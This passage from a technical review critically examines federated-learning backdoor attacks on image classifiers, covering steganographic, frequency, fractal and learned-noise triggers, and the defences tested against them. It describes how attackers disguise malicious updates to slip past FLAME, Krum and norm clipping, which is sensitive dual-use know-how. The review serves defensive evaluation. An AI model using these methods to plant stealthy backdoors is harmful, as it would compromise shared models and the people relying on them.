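| Bottom 50% | 0.85 | 31.60% |

These rates average about 47% when weighted by group size, but the backdoor almost always works for a few clients. Lai, Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a client whose mix of characters resembles the attacker's sends updates that point closer to the malicious direction, and so ends up with a more vulnerable model.

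Part of the pattern follows from the ranking itself. Attack success is half of the ranking score, so the top group must have a high attack success rate. A client whose images mostly belong to the target class also scores well on both halves without any backdoor. With 62 classes, there are too few such clients to explain the whole table, but they could account for much of the top 1%.

This problem is more serious for HNTroj. Lai, Phan and colleagues report that a single compromised client backdoored ten honest clients on CIFAR-10 and 22 on Fashion-MNIST, despite differential privacy. They counted any client with an attack success rate above 40%. But each client held two of the ten classes, so about 20 of the 100 clients would have had images of the target class, often making up around half of their data. An accurate model without a backdoor would label those images as the target class, giving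 many of these clients a score above 40%. Unless the researchers excluded such images without reporting it, clean models could have produced about the same counts.

### What the warp contributes

Neither paper tests the same attack with a patch, so the results cannot show whether a warp evades federated defences better than a visible trigger. The available evidence suggests that the warp contributes little. With the same kind of warp and one compromised client, attack success ranged from about 10% to 44% depending on how the attacker produced the malicious updates.

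The warp would matter more when someone inspects the finished model or the images submitted to it. Both papers state that warping evades Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and STRIP, but they rely on Nguyen and Tran's experiments for this. Lai, Phan and colleagues reason that the same detectors should fail against their attack because it leaves the warp unchanged. That may hold for STRIP, but it is less certain for defences that examine the model, because federated training only brings the shared model near the attacker's model, and honest clients keep changing it. Fine-tuning on clean images largely removed the warping backdoor in centralised tests, so it would be an obvious defence to try on a model attacked with CollaPois.

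## Federated tests by attack designers: steganography and frequency patterns

Besides warps, attack designers have tested two other kinds of faint trigger in federated learning, hidden messages and patterns mixed into an image's frequencies. The most useful experiment compares a frequency trigger with and without disguised updates. The trigger almost never worked against any of five defences without the disguise, but worked more than 90% of the time with it. The tests of hidden messages are weaker evidence about evasion because they mostly leave out the defences a server would use.

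### SAB, a steganographic attack

Xu, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *SAB*, used the StegaStamp encoder to hide a short string in each poisoned image, much as Li, Li and colleagues had done in central training. They simulated 3,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and one of the ten was always malicious during the attack. If clients were selected at random, an attacker would on average need 300 compromised clients to have one in each round, and a single compromised client would take part once in 300 rounds.

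The attack stopped at some point between rounds 300 and 400, and only honest clients trained the model after that. Xu and colleagues compared their trigger with a 5 × 5 patch and with a distributed patch, whose pieces different clients teach separately. These are the attack success rates near the end of the attack and long after it:

| Dataset | Round | Steganographic | Patch | Distributed patch |
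|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 98.71% | 97.58% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 90.35% | 78.01% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 300 | 99.02% | 100% | 96.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 100% | 99.22% | 88.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 100% | 96.14% | 59.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 99.82% | 84.97% | 48.67% |

The server used no defence in these runs, so the table measures how long the backdoor lasts, not whether it evades defences. On CIFAR-10, the steganographic trigger's success rate was one percentage point higher than the patch's at round 300 and 12 points higher at round 1,000. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the model learned the patch faster (93.4% at round 100, against 64.8%), but the two triggers ended almost level. Every CIFAR-100 success rate is a multiple of 1/512, which suggests a test on 512 images. If so, the final difference between the two triggers is four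 images.

The Fashion-MNIST results are harder to trust. Xu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of about 99.9%, but *Security of Visual Neural Networks* (Qiao, 2025) reports 92.4% on the same dataset without any attack. A gap that large suggests Xu and colleagues tested on images the model had already seen, or made some other error.

It is also unclear how much the trigger itself contributes. SAB changes which parts of an update the attacker sends, to make the backdoor last longer. Xu and colleagues ran their attack with and without these changes and found that they prolonged the backdoor and raised its success rate. They describe the changes only for SAB, so they probably didn't apply them to the patches. A patch sent in the same way might have lasted just as long.

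Xu and colleagues argue that the trigger itself should help the attack evade defences. A patch in a fixed place, they say, affects fixed positions in the update, where noise or deletion can remove its effect, while a trigger that covers the whole image spreads its influence. This is doubtful for the networks they used. A convolutional filter slides across the whole image, so the same parameters process a patch wherever it is. A ResNet also averages over all positions before its final layer. The trigger's position in the image therefore has little bearing on where its effects appear in the update.

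Xu and colleagues tested the defences STRIP, Grad-CAM and differential privacy. Under STRIP, the entropy of steganographic images overlapped with that of clean images, while a simple threshold could separate patched images from clean ones. The Grad-CAM heat maps centred on the patches but were spread out for the steganographic trigger. Both results match the predictions and the earlier experiments in central training. The evidence is again histograms and example pictures, without detection rates.

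Under differential privacy, the steganographic backdoor faded more gradually than the patch backdoors, though Xu and colleagues show this only as curves. Clean accuracy also fell. Their description of the defence mentions added noise but no limit on the length of an update. Without that limit, an attacker can still send an unusually large update, so this was a weak version of the defence.

They did not test activation clustering, pruning, Krum or any other form of robust aggregation. The "smaller distances to benign samples" in SAB's abstract are distances between images, not updates. They were measured with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays similar when two pictures look alike. The distances were larger on Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes appear on a plain black background.

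### An earlier steganographic attack

*Dual Model Replacement* appeared in April 2024, a few months before SAB. Its encoder hides one bit in every pixel, which would be 1,024 bits in a CIFAR-10 photograph, compared with 100 bits in a standard StegaStamp image. The attacker can hide a message in either half of the image or in both, and each of the three options leads to a different target label.

The hidden message does little to conceal this attack from the server. The compromised client submits a model that the attacker backdoored in advance, and gives its update extra weight so that it dominates the average. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, norm clipping stopped a patch attack that also used enlarged updates. It should work here too, because a fainter trigger does not make the update smaller.

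Federated tests of steganographic triggers from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. More recent attacks use frequency patterns or learned noise instead.

### Chironex and its frequency trigger

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain*, introduced an attack called Chironex. Its trigger relies on the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. The attacker mixes some of the slow waves of a second picture, a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the image and converts the result back to pixels. Because the transform is linear, the paper's formula simplifies to

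$$\varphi(x) = x + \omega\,\big[\text{low}(c) - \text{low}(x)\big]$$

where $c$ is the cartoon, $\text{low}(\cdot)$ keeps only the slow waves, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the mixture. Suppose $\omega$ is 0.1, and an area has a coarse brightness of 120 in the photograph and 220 in the cartoon. The area becomes brighter by 0.1 × (220 − 120) = 10 steps, and its fine detail does not change.

The trigger is therefore effectively a blurred cartoon blended into the image. It resembles the blended cartoon that Qi and colleagues tested in centralised training, and part of it, $\omega\,\text{low}(c)$, is the same in every image.

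Chironex also disguises the updates. During the attacker's training, one penalty keeps the malicious model close to an honest one, and another limits the influence of neurons that serve mainly the backdoor. Qiao compares this with ordinary backdoor training, apparently using the same trigger, and with a distributed patch. The backdoor changes one class into another, which on CIFAR-10 means that dogs become horses. The attack success rates on CIFAR-10 are averages over ten runs:

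| Defence | Frequency trigger, ordinary updates | Distributed patch | Frequency trigger, disguised updates (Chironex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 93.4% | 98.5% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Median | 9.7% | 42.6% | 93.4% |
| Robust learning rate | 0.0% | 51.5% | 95.7% |
| FLAME | 8.4% | 11.6% | 91.5% |
| DeepSight | 5.1% | 32.9% | 98.0% |

DeepSight groups updates partly by what they reveal about the labels in a client's data, and discards suspicious groups. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), the undisguised trigger scored 0% under all five defences, while Chironex scored at least 93%.

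The faint trigger with ordinary updates did no better than the visible distributed patch under any of these defences, and usually did much worse. The two attacks differ in more than the trigger, so a better test is to remove Chironex's penalties one at a time while keeping its trigger. On Fashion-MNIST against FLAME, attack success was almost 100% with both penalties, about 20% without the penalty on backdoor neurons, and 0% without the penalty on distance.

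Qiao and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a stealthier trigger naturally makes malicious updates more like honest ones. They do not test this claim, and their results give it little support. Elsewhere, Qiao attributes Chironex's stealth to its control of the model's parameters rather than to the images.

The disguise worked well against FLAME. On CIFAR-10, FLAME caught a little over 40% of malicious updates but also flagged around 40% of honest ones, which is about what a server would achieve by rejecting clients at random. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it caught only about 20% of malicious updates and removed honest clients more often than malicious ones.

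### How far the Chironex results can be trusted

The stated attacker is weak because it controls only ten of 1,000 clients. The server selects ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds, so fewer than one round in ten includes a malicious client. However, nearly all the main results for Chironex are identical to those Qiao lists elsewhere for 100 compromised clients. The main comparison therefore probably used 100 compromised clients, which would put one malicious client in each round on average.

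Chironex achieved attack success rates of 90% to 96% on CIFAR-10 with ten compromised clients under the median, robust learning rate, FLAME and DeepSight defences. With only one compromised client, its success rate under these defences fell to between 20% and 36%.

Even that is surprisingly high. On average, the server would select a single client only twice in 200 rounds, and in about 13% of runs it would never select that client. Results should then vary widely from run to run. Yet without a defence, the reported standard deviation was only 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on MNIST. It seems more likely that the malicious client took part on a fixed schedule.

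A more basic problem is that the robust learning rate results don't fit the reported settings. Qiao sets the voting threshold at 40, but with ten clients per round, the votes for and against can differ by at most ten, so the server would have reversed every step and the model could not have learned anything. Since accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 89%, the experiment must have used a different threshold or many more clients per round.

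Some of the zeros also look too exact. A CIFAR-10 model with 89% accuracy would normally mistake at least a few dogs for horses even without a backdoor, so "0.0%" probably means "close to zero".

In the main experiments, all clients had similar data. This makes unusual updates easier to spot, but it also helps Chironex, whose attacker uses the compromised clients' data to estimate what an honest update would look like. On FEMNIST, attack success stayed above 90% as clients' data became less similar, except under robust learning rate, where it fell to about 75%. At the most extreme setting, it dropped sharply under both robust learning rate and the median. Qiao and colleagues say this happened because the attacker could no longer imitate honest updates. But clean accuracy also fell by more than 50 points in these tests, so the two defences had largely stopped producing a usable model.

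### A fractal in the corner

Wang, Shen and Lam (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Threats*, tried to improve the distributed patch with a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole. They chose the Koch curve, which is built from a line by repeatedly replacing each straight segment with four segments a third as long. They argue that splitting an ordinary patch among clients weakens it, while each piece of a fractal keeps much of the complete pattern's strength.

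The trigger is semi-transparent and sits in a fixed corner, taking up 10% to 15% of the image's width, or three to five pixels on CIFAR-10. At that size, the segments would be less than two pixels long after one step of the construction and less than one pixel after two. A trigger that small cannot show the repeated structure the argument depends on, so the CIFAR-10 version is in practice a faint patch.

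With 10 of 100 clients compromised, the fractal attack reached a success rate of 92.3% on CIFAR-10. The distributed patch reached 78.5%, although it used about 60% more poisoned images. Wang, Shen and Lam then measured detection by five defences: Neural Cleanse, FoolsGold, ABS (which scans a finished model for suspicious neurons), FL-Defender (which filters client updates) and a spectral filter. Detection rates ranged from 8.7% to 14.9% for the fractal and from 29.5% to 41.7% for the distributed patch.

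These figures are weak evidence of evasion. They lack false-alarm rates and do not show how well the backdoor worked after each defence. Even the visible patch escaped detection more than half the time, so the defences may have been poorly tuned. Some of the rates are also unclear. Neural Cleanse gives one verdict per model, so ten runs with one model each could produce only multiples of 10%, not 14.9%. FoolsGold normally reweights clients rather than flagging them.

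The fractal shape alone was not stealthy either. In one test, a detector caught 41.2% of attacks with the plain fractal and 35.1% with the distributed patch. The rate fell to 12.3% only when the attackers also varied the pattern's angles during training.

### A fractal spread over the image

*Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger that is closer to an invisible distortion. The trigger combines a fractal pattern at several scales and spreads it across many of the image's frequencies, so that no narrow band stands out. The researchers simulated 100 clients with uneven data (α = 0.5) and selected ten per round. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the attack success rate was 89.2% with 5% of the data poisoned.

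The attack needed to poison 5% of the data to reach 85% success on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but about 12% on a vision transformer. Wang, Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts between layers that carry the pattern through the network. The same attack could therefore look strong or weak depending on the model a paper uses.

Noise from differential privacy clearly weakened the backdoor:

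| Noise level | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 89.2% |
| 0.05 | 70.1% |
| 0.10 | 58.7% |
| 0.20 | 37.8% |

The paper doesn't report clean accuracy at these noise levels, so we don't know how much this protection reduces it. Under Krum, the attack kept more of its success than model replacement, a distributed patch or label poisoning did, but the paper shows this only in a graph. The paper also calls Spectral Signatures a frequency-based detector, but the established filter of that name works on activations and needs the training images, so it is unclear which method the researchers ran.

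One of their experiments does seem to isolate the effect of the trigger. When they replaced the fractal with a static pattern and kept everything else the same, attack success fell from 89.2% to 72.5%, and the share of attacks caught by an anomaly detector rose from 18.5% to 62.3%. The average similarity between malicious and honest updates fell from 0.87 to 0.68. This appears to contradict the prediction that a trigger's appearance makes little difference at the server.

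However, the comparison favours the fractal. The attacker compromises the clients whose models have the highest ratio of response to the fractal to response to a static trigger. Suppose one client scores 3 for the fractal and 1 for the static trigger, and another scores 4 for both. The attacker picks the first client because its ratio is 3 and the other's is 1, although the static trigger would work better on the second. Using the same rule to test the static trigger therefore puts that trigger at a disadvantage. The rule is also unrealistic because it requires the server to send test images to clients and lets the attacker choose any client.

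The paper's conclusion describes an attack with a different name, a trigger based on the edges of objects, and a success rate of 94.5% on CIFAR-10. None of this matches the rest of the paper, so the results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

### Which defences the researchers tested

The table lists the tests of the four main attacks. Percentages for Chironex are attack success rates across all four datasets, first with ordinary updates and then with disguised ones. An empty cell means the researchers did not report a test.

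| Defence | Hidden message (SAB) | Frequency blend (Chironex) | Corner fractal (2025) | Spread fractal (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | | | | |
| Pruning | | | | |
| Neural Cleanse | | | 14.9% detected | |
| ABS | | | 13.5% detected | |
| STRIP | Entropy like that of clean images | | | |
| Grad-CAM | No bright spot | | | |
| Spectral filters | | | 12.3% detected | Detected less often than static triggers; method unclear |
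| Krum | | | | Kept more success than other attacks; graph only |
| Median | | 0–10%, then 93–100% | | |
| Norm clipping | | 0%, then 98% | | |
| Robust learning rate | | 0%, then 96–100%; settings unclear | | |
| FLAME | | 0–8%, then 92–98% | | |
| DeepSight | | 0–5%, then 94–98% | | |
| FoolsGold | | | 8.7% detected | |
| FL-Defender | | | 10.2% detected | |
| Differential privacy | Faded more slowly than patches; curves only | | | Success fell from 89.2% to 37.8% |

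## Federated tests by attack designers: learned perturbations

Learned perturbations should be the hardest invisible triggers for a server to stop, because the attacker fits them to the model under attack. The experiments partly support this. These attacks often reached success rates above 90% under robust aggregation, although Krum and robust learning rate stopped one of them on handwritten digits. But noise tuned to a model can fool that model even if it has no backdoor. Only one of the four main teams checked for this effect, and its trigger worked on 77% of images in a model that no client had poisoned.

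### IBA under six defences

*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies LIRA's type of trigger, which limits the change to each colour value, to federated learning. The attacker trains the noise generator against a compromised client's copy of the shared model, then trains that copy to give the altered images the target label.

According to the supplement to *IBA*, the server selected ten of 200 clients per round. One malicious client took part in every tenth round, which is about how often random selection would pick a malicious client if two of the 200 were compromised. This attacker is much weaker than the one in the SAB experiments.

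RFA, one of the six defences, replaces the average of the updates with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The table gives attack success rates, with the last column showing a version of the attack that also limits how far the malicious model may move from the shared one.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, constrained update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
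| None | 85.63% | 98.03% | 94.51% | 83.80% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 98.03% | 100% | 90.70% | 96.70% |
| Norm clipping | 95.11% | 100% | 91.97% | 98.73% |
| Multi-Krum | 79.50% | 81.27% | 87.03% | 97.16% |
| FoolsGold | 76.46% | 80.08% | 91.39% | 76.78% |
| Robust learning rate | 63.94% | 12.60% | 89.67% | 65.14% |
| Krum | 27.07% | 14.13% | 86.57% | 50.33% |

On MNIST, the trigger alone failed almost completely against Krum and robust learning rate. Even a model without a backdoor scored 9.25% on this dataset, apparently because the measure includes images that already belong to the target class.

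Nguyen and colleagues discount robust learning rate and Krum because they lower clean accuracy by "3–10%". The objection is fair for robust learning rate on MNIST, where clean accuracy fell by nine points. On CIFAR-10, however, it fell by only 0.4 points with robust learning rate and 2.6 with Krum. Krum therefore gave substantial protection on CIFAR-10 with a modest loss of accuracy, at least until the attacker constrained the update.

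No defence worked well on Tiny ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its 200 classes and very uneven client data make honest updates differ widely, which would weaken defences that look for outliers. Results also varied by dataset in a later benchmark, *BackDFL* (2026), where six defences kept IBA's success rate below 10% on traffic signs but none did on CIFAR-10.

Constraining the update helped the attack most against defences that measure distances between updates. On CIFAR-10, it raised attack success by almost 18 points under Multi-Krum and by 23 under Krum, but made almost no difference under FoolsGold or robust learning rate. On MNIST, it raised attack success under Krum from 14.13% to 87.48%. As with Chironex, some of the evasion came from a technique unrelated to the image.

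The defence tests did not include a visible trigger, so they cannot show whether learned noise evades these defences better than a patch would. Small differences in the table may also mean little. On CIFAR-10, the attack did better under RFA and norm clipping than with no defence, and Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why.

### How faint the noise was

IBA starts with strong noise, which is easier for the generator to learn, and reduces it as the attack proceeds. With the reported settings, the limit on each colour value is

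$$\varepsilon_t = \max\!\big(0.05,\; 0.3 \times 0.999^{\,t}\big)$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds since poisoning began. The limit falls so slowly that it would still be 0.18 after 500 rounds, the length of the defence experiments, and would take about 1,790 rounds to reach 0.05. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.18 allows changes of 46 steps out of 255. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that noise on MNIST usually becomes indiscernible below 0.01. Unless they tested with much fainter noise than these settings imply, some of the success rates belong to a trigger that people could see.

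The strength of the noise also affects what the success rates measure. The attacker begins poisoning only once the trigger fools the client's own, honestly trained model on 85% of images. After poisoning, the attack success rate on the shared CIFAR-10 model was almost the same, at 85.63%.

The poisoning may still have had an effect, because noise fitted to one client's model may work less well on the shared one. The low rates under Krum also show that the trigger does not work on every model. To separate the effect of the poisoning from that of the trigger itself, the researchers would have had to test the trained trigger on a shared model that had received no malicious updates. Their baseline of 9.52% on CIFAR-10 does not appear to come from such a test, since a clean model would score about the same on images with no trigger.

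The same problem affects the durability results. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker left after round 400. Over the next 250 rounds, the attack's success rate fell only from 87.51% to 83.16%, while that of a distributed patch fell from 69.63% to 42.55%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this durability partly to poisoning parameters that honest clients rarely change. But noise that fools an ordinary model would also keep working after the attacker left.

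### Neural Cleanse and heat maps

Nguyen and colleagues report that IBA passes Neural Cleanse, but they state the test's decision rule backwards. They write that an anomaly index below 2 indicates a backdoor, whereas Neural Cleanse flags labels with an index above 2. Their conclusion still follows the correct rule, because they count IBA's low index as a success for the attack.

The result is therefore probably sound, and it matches the prediction that a search for one small pattern will miss noise that varies between images. The test is limited, though, because Neural Cleanse's results vary between runs and the IBA experiment compares only a few index values.

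The Grad-CAM heat maps were nearly identical for clean images and images with the trigger, while a patch showed up as a visible spot. This also fits the prediction, although the evidence is a set of example pictures.

### FTA under eight defences

*FTA* limits the Euclidean norm of its generator's noise. Nguyen and colleagues advise against this because it allows the noise to be concentrated in a small area, where Neural Cleanse could find it more easily.

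The FTA experiments used between 1,000 and 3,000 clients, of which about 0.1% were compromised. That percentage understates the attacker's strength, because the experiments guaranteed the attacker a place in the rounds it attacked. On CIFAR-10, one client in 1,000 was compromised and ten were selected per round, so random selection would include the compromised client once in 100 rounds on average. Yet without a defence, the attack reached nearly 83% within 50 rounds.

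Two of the defences have not come up before. SignSGD uses only the direction of each client's change to a parameter, and SparseFed keeps only the largest changes in the clipped average.

| Defence | FTA's attack success |
|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Above 98% on FEMNIST; less affected than other attacks elsewhere |
| FLAME | Above 99% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet; up to 20 points lower on Fashion-MNIST |
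| Multi-Krum | Nearly 100% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet; about 10 points lower on FEMNIST |
| Trimmed mean | 99.9% on CIFAR-10, about 96% on Fashion-MNIST and FEMNIST; much weaker on Tiny ImageNet |
| RFA | Best of the tested attacks on three datasets, level with a patch on FEMNIST; graphs only |
| SignSGD | 94% on Fashion-MNIST, 99% on Tiny ImageNet |
| FoolsGold | Needed 25 more rounds on Fashion-MNIST |
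| SparseFed | 90% on Tiny ImageNet by round 150 |

Unlike IBA's defence tests, these tests include visible triggers, and the learned trigger did better than they did. Under Multi-Krum on FEMNIST, for example, the patch triggers' success rate fell to zero. FLAME stopped the other attacks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but was weak against all of them on FEMNIST and Tiny ImageNet, where honest clients' updates already point in very different directions.

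The comparison may not isolate the effect of the trigger. *Robust backdoor attack against federated learning* (Chen, 2023), the master's thesis behind FTA, describes an extra step that limits the size of the malicious update. The procedure in the FTA paper does not include this step. If the experiments used it, it would explain part of the advantage under norm clipping and Multi-Krum.

The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet models were also far from fully trained, because the attack began at the start of training. After 100 rounds without an attack, their clean accuracy was only 61.73% and 25.21%. According to *FTA*, an early start makes the attack harder because honest updates are large then. But a poor classifier may be easier to fool, and the experiments do not include the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model.

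### What the feature plots show

*FTA* argues that triggered images share the internal features of the target class. As evidence, it uses t-SNE to plot the output of the last convolutional layer for 1,000 ordinary images and 100 triggered ones. Images with a patch formed a separate cluster, while images with the learned trigger overlapped with the target class. Other plots show that FTA's malicious updates resembled honest ones more closely than the patch attack's did.

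The text says the feature plot is for CIFAR-10, but the plot's caption says Fashion-MNIST. The caption is probably right, because the plot's target label is 7, which is the label for sneakers, the attack's target on Fashion-MNIST. The target on CIFAR-10 was trucks, which have the label 9.

*FTA* acknowledges that people can easily see the noise on Fashion-MNIST, so the main picture of hidden features seems to come from a visible trigger. Similarity scores do not reveal this problem, because the Fashion-MNIST images had a structural similarity of 0.9967 to the originals, almost as high as the 0.9978 on CIFAR-10.

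The overlap suggests that activation clustering would fail even for a defender with access to the training images. But the researchers did not test this defence, and two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can still differ in the full set of activations.

*SPA* (2025), a later attack, provides some support for the link between features and stealth. It reports that giving triggered images internal features similar to those of the target class helps malicious clients blend in, but also weakens the backdoor, especially when the trigger is fixed. SPA therefore optimises the trigger as well.

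### FLIP: an argument without a test

*FTA* repeatedly states that its trigger evades FLIP, a defence in which clients reconstruct possible triggers and train the model to resist them. The researchers did not test this claim. They argue that FLIP looks for one pattern that works on every image, while FTA produces different noise for each.

That prediction is reasonable, but the search could still succeed if the model had also learned a simpler pattern, as Nguyen and Tran's first warped models had. The researchers also give only arguments for their claims about three other defences, FLTrust, DnC and FLCert. FLAME was one of the eight defences they tested.

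### Feature aggregation: a trigger that works without poisoning

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used one faint pattern for each possible target class. Each pattern covers the whole image and changes no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, but it is the same for every image. Each compromised client trains its own version, and the attacker averages them.

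The poisoned training images keep their correct labels. During training, for example, the attacker adds the cat pattern only to photographs of cats. At test time, the attacker adds it to other images to make the model classify them as cats.

Hao and colleagues tested their attack with 30% of 100 clients compromised and similar data on every client. Its average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 88.83%. Under the FLAME defence, its success rate was 90.91%, while that of a distributed patch fell from 93.8% to 3.2%. They conclude that their attack escapes detection better than patches do.

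Their control experiment suggests a different interpretation. They applied the finished patterns to a model that had received no poisoned updates, and 77.39% of images still received the target label. Poisoning added only 11.44 percentage points. Attack success might therefore have stayed near 77% even if FLAME had rejected every malicious update.

The correct labels help explain why poisoning added so little. If the model already assigns a 99% probability to "cat" for a cat photograph with the cat pattern, the factor in the final-layer formula is only 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the ship mislabelled as a cat. Training on such images changes the model very little, so the update looks ordinary.

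Noise can make a model misclassify an image even if the model has no backdoor. A server cannot prevent this by filtering updates, because no update has to be malicious. Hao and colleagues therefore also tried processing the images. A purifier called NRP lowered attack success from 88.83% to 72.85% and clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Reducing the number of colour levels lowered attack success to 59.22%, but clean accuracy fell by 20 points.

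The comparison with patches has another weakness. Without a defence, clean accuracy ranged from 57.4% to 89.8% across the other backdoor attacks, which suggests that training conditions differed. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing attacks with such different triggers may be unfair.

### Task distinction: noise with no stated limit

Most learned triggers push an image towards the target class. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a pattern that changes the model's output as much as possible, whatever the original prediction. They argue that separating the backdoor from the main task in this way stops honest updates from gradually erasing it. Their attack, EDBA, also penalises the distance between the malicious model and the shared one.

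It is doubtful whether this trigger counts as invisible. Wang and colleagues set no limit on its strength, and the pattern starts as random values between 0 and 1. They describe the final changes as subtle, but support this only with sample pictures.

They compared seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with uneven client data. The table shows attack success rates for four of them. Neurotoxin uses a fixed patch but mainly changes parameters that honest clients rarely update. FreqFed groups updates by their frequency content.

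| Attack | No defence | Krum | FLAME | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 9.43% | 22.76% | 9.27% | 9.64% |
| Neurotoxin (patch) | 95.15% | 95.30% | 94.54% | 95.41% |
| IBA (learned noise) | 99.42% | 91.69% | 21.28% | 17.04% |
| EDBA (optimised pattern) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neurotoxin's visible patch did far better than IBA's learned noise under FLAME and FreqFed. How the attacker changed the model evidently mattered more here than how faint the trigger was. IBA's clean accuracy also fell from 88.66% without a defence to 64.21% under FLAME, so that run may have had other problems.

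The BadNets result is also suspicious. The server used no defence and the attacker controlled a quarter of the clients, yet the patch scored no higher than it would on a clean model. Because the patch never worked, a comparison with it is not evidence about evasion.

An attacker who controls a quarter of 200 clients is very strong. With ten clients per round, an average of 2.5 are malicious. Krum's guarantee for ten updates covers at most three malicious ones, and random selection would exceed that limit in about 22% of rounds. When Wang and colleagues used a weaker attacker, with one malicious client in every tenth round, EDBA still reached 95.71% on CIFAR-10, but they tested it without a defence.

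### What the designers controlled

An attack designer has good reason to tune an attack against a defence, because a real attacker might do the same. One success against a properly configured defence shows that the defence can fail. But the designers also configure the defence, and in several of these tests they left it weak.

Nguyen and colleagues set the voting threshold of robust learning rate to 1, although the range they quote from the defence's designers is 2 to 9 in this setting. With ten clients, a threshold of 1 means the server reverses a step only when the vote is tied five to five. On CIFAR-10, they also gave the server's norm clipping and the attacker's own constraint the same limit, so clipping could never shorten a constrained update. These lenient settings make the low success rates they report for their own attack, such as 12.60% on MNIST under robust learning rate, especially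 credible.

The honest clients' training settings also affect the results. Lachnit and Karame examined 15 papers and found that researchers vary the attacker's settings widely but do little tuning of the honest clients' settings. In the tests of A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger to survive future changes in the model, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. A lower learning rate makes honest updates smaller and less able to overwrite a backdoor.

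Lachnit and Karame repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate. Attack success after the attacker left fell by about 42%, and the time it stayed above 50% fell by up to 79%. Clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. With more careful tuning, they cut the time the backdoor lasted by 98.6% and lost only 2.9 points of clean accuracy, without using any defence.

Some later papers test their attacks against a wider range of defences. *DOPA* (2025) uses one compromised client among 100 and tests 13 ways of combining updates, including plain averaging. Its main success rate is an average over rounds 51 to 60, so it reflects a short attack early in training.

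None of the teams tested the four main attacks against activation clustering, pruning, fine-tuning or STRIP. A fine-tuning test would be particularly informative, because fine-tuning largely removed warping backdoors in central training. It might do much less against a trigger like Hao and colleagues', which mostly exploits weaknesses that a model has even without poisoning.

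## Tests by the designers of federated defences

Defence designers have adapted pruning and fine-tuning to federated learning and added methods that compare models, reconstruct triggers or plant probes in the shared model. Many of these defences did well in their designers' tests, but most of the tests used visible patches as triggers.

### What a server without data can still use

Every honest client has the clean images that pruning needs, so designers could spread pruning over the clients. Activation clustering needs the poisoned images, which only compromised clients hold, so a federated substitute for it has to compare models instead of images.

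FLARE is one such substitute. According to *PenTiDef* (2026), which proposes a defence for intrusion detection in industrial networks, the server runs an auxiliary dataset through each client's model and records the activations of the second-to-last layer. It uses these to give each model a trust score and filters out models with low scores. FedCC, a related method, compares each client's representations with those of the shared model and needs no auxiliary data, but *PenTiDef* warns that it may be unstable when client data is non-IID.

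The server's images contain no trigger, so FLARE can expose a backdoor only if learning the backdoor also changed how the model responds to ordinary images. A learned perturbation that reuses the target class's features may change those responses little. A warp could change them more, especially with Nguyen and Tran's noise mode, because the model has to learn fine distinctions about edges, which ordinary images also contain.

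### Pruning by vote

In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) let the clients decide which neurons to prune. After training, each client ranks the neurons by activation. The server averages these rankings, as in the version that Fang and Chen describe, and removes the least active neurons until accuracy on a small validation set drops. In a simpler version, the server sets the percentage of neurons to remove and each client votes on which ones. A server without validation images can ask the clients to report their accuracy.

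Clients send ranks instead of raw activations partly because a compromised client could report extreme values. With ten clients and 50 neurons, one false ranking can shift a neuron's average position by at most 49/10 = 4.9 places. That could stop the server from removing a neuron near the cut-off, but not one that all the honest clients rank among the least active, because the server removed 30 to 40 of the 50 neurons in the main experiments.

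The main tests used MNIST, with one compromised client among ten and a small pixel pattern as the trigger. Wu and colleagues tried 18 combinations of original and target digit. Pruning by rank brought the attack success rate below 10% in five of them, and pruning by vote did so in seven. When the attacker wanted nines classified as ones, pruning by rank cut attack success to 0.4%, but when the target was five, it stayed at 99.9%. The researchers suggest that backdoors sometimes use the same neurons as ordinary images. A warp should survive pruning for the same reason, but in these tests a few visible pixels also survived it in most cases. Surviving federated pruning is therefore weak evidence that an invisible trigger has any advantage over a patch.

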